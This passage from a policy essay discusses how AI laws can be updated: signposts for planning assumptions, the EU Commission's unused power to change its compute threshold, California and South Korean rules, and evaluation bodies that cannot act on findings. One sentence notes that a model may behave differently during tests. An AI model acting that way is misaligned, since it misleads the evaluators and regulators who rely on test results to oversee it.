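3. They choose a signpost, which is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming vulnerable. It might be an agent that correctly names one patient in ten in a controlled test.
4. They define shaping actions, which in this case would help to keep the assumption true. The government could limit who may download the records.
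5. They define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Officials could draft the clause that would bring the records back under the privacy law.

The legislature could put the results in a schedule to the Act. The schedule would resemble the register that horizon scanners could keep, except that a named body would have to check each signpost by a set date. If that body reported that a signpost had been reached, the responsible minister would have to respond by a deadline, and a draft repair would already be available.

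The schedule would be incomplete at first. Dewar and colleagues warn that organisations rarely write down all their important assumptions, and that the unstated ones emerge only after study. The legislature should therefore let regulators and outsiders propose new entries.

Dewar and colleagues also want signposts that nobody can manipulate to mislead the planners. That is difficult for AI, because a company may hold the only data on its own model and the model may behave differently during tests. Independent testers should check signposts wherever possible. There is also little proof that the method produces better plans. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term could prove it, and they rely instead on Army planners having found it useful.

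### Update powers in AI law

The European Commission can already change the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, it must amend the threshold in light of technological developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect within about six months of the Commission notifying them.

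The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. Tens of models were likely to pass it within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, still give the threshold as 10^25 operations.

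The article also does not specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a wish to cover only the leading models is a reason to raise it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to review the list of banned AI practices every year, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Lawmakers added to the list in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, bans AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The lawmakers cited the duty to keep the list under review and the widespread use of these systems since 2024 as reasons for the change.

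That does not prove that a scheduled review found the problem. People had been using Grok to make such images six months earlier, and the resulting scandal was obvious without a review. Lawmakers were also already working on a suitable bill, which the Commission had proposed in 2025 to simplify the Act. So they closed this gap through the full legislative procedure, while the Commission apparently did not use its quicker power over the threshold.

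Under California's SB 53, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so nobody has tested the process yet.

South Korea put its compute threshold in a presidential decree, which the government can amend without passing a new Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, the rule covers a model only if it exceeds 10^26 operations and also meets a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. If the government lowered the number to cover smaller models that had become dangerous, the state-of-the-art test might still exclude them.

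### Institutes that can test but not act

The power to update a rule is of little use if the evidence does not reach whoever holds it. Schwab and colleagues studied how 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, govern general-purpose AI. Eleven had an AI safety institute or another body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office could act on what it found. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026, three days after the study's data cutoff.

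Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which only six were in binding law. At most two of those six required the company that built a model to evaluate it. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment, sometimes as one option among several. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot make a company change a model.

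These counts may understate what governments achieve in practice, because Schwab and colleagues classified legal texts. A Japanese expert told them that people take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", whatever its formal status.

An AI institute may not need power over AI companies if it can report to a regulator that has it. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot rewrite aviation rules, but its recommendations have an effect because they go to authorities that can act on them. Its independence from the regulator also leaves it free to criticise the regulator's decisions. In most of the 20 jurisdictions, when an AI institute finds a dangerous model, there is no regulator with power over the developer to act on the finding. Australia's plan to pair its institute with a new regulator for frontier AI would come closer to the aviation system, provided the regulator has to respond to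 the institute's findings.

### Objections to easy updating

A power to change a law quickly can weaken democratic control. In the EU, the Parliament or the Council can veto the Commission's delegated acts and can revoke its power to make them at any time, but an act takes effect if neither objects. The power lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it. In South Korea, the government can affect who the AI statute covers, because a decree defines the exemption for AI used solely for national defence or security.

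Frequent changes also make it harder to know what the law requires. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the government may soon soften or remove. A company that will spend months training a model needs to know at the start which duties will apply. Legislators could apply a new threshold only to training that begins after a set date, but models already in training would then be exempt.

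Lobbyists get another chance to influence a rule each time officials reopen it, and Dickinson points out that the public has less reason to organise than the big technology companies do, because the harm from a bad rule is spread across so many people. McCray and colleagues suspect that campaign groups hesitate to support regular reviews because they would have to fight better-funded opponents repeatedly. They also suspect that companies would rather have a poor rule that stays the same than one that keeps changing. When an independent body publishes its assessment of the evidence first, as in the air pollution programme, it is harder for either side to misrepresent that evidence.

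A review can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. The air pollution reviews did both, which is reasonable if the evidence supported each change. The EU's 2026 amendments are more worrying. Lawmakers added the ban on sexual images, but they also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. They delayed most duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

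Under another amendment, whether an AI system has a "safety function" depends on the provider's intended purpose. Having a safety function helps to determine whether the system counts as high-risk. A test based on stated purpose can miss products like Australia's AI scribes, which did more than their developers said.

The lawmakers said they were not reducing protection, and pointed to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will not take full effect until 2028. So lawmakers had evidence about the burden of preparing for the high-risk duties, but could not yet know how well those duties would protect people.

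A legislature can let ministers extend a safety rule quickly but require a new statute to relax it. The 2026 amendments set a similar limit by letting the Commission restrict duplicated requirements for certain products only where other EU law protects people equally well. However, a one-way power makes mistakes hard to undo, so ministers may hesitate to use it.

Requiring the minister to respond publicly to a reported gap avoids most of these objections, because the rule stays the same until someone changes it by the usual route. The minister would have to say by a deadline whether the gap was real and what the government would do about it, or give reasons for doing nothing. If publishing the details would help an attacker, the minister could give them to a parliamentary committee in private. The British government has already accepted a three-month deadline for answering the Regulatory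 Horizons Council.

Since 1946, people affected by a US federal rule have been able to ask the agency to amend it, and the agency must explain why if it declines to consider the request. The White House's budget office later went further by asking the public which rules needed adjustment. In 2002 it reported 71 nominations. Agencies had to answer 23 of them with a written defence of the rule. By 2004 the office had evidently abandoned the exercise, even though Congress had required it.

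Courts can enforce a government's duty to respond, as they did when they ordered overdue air pollution reviews to begin, but this duty does not require the government to agree. A duty to give reasons can also delay a repair, as it did when a court annulled APHIS's new rule on engineered crops.
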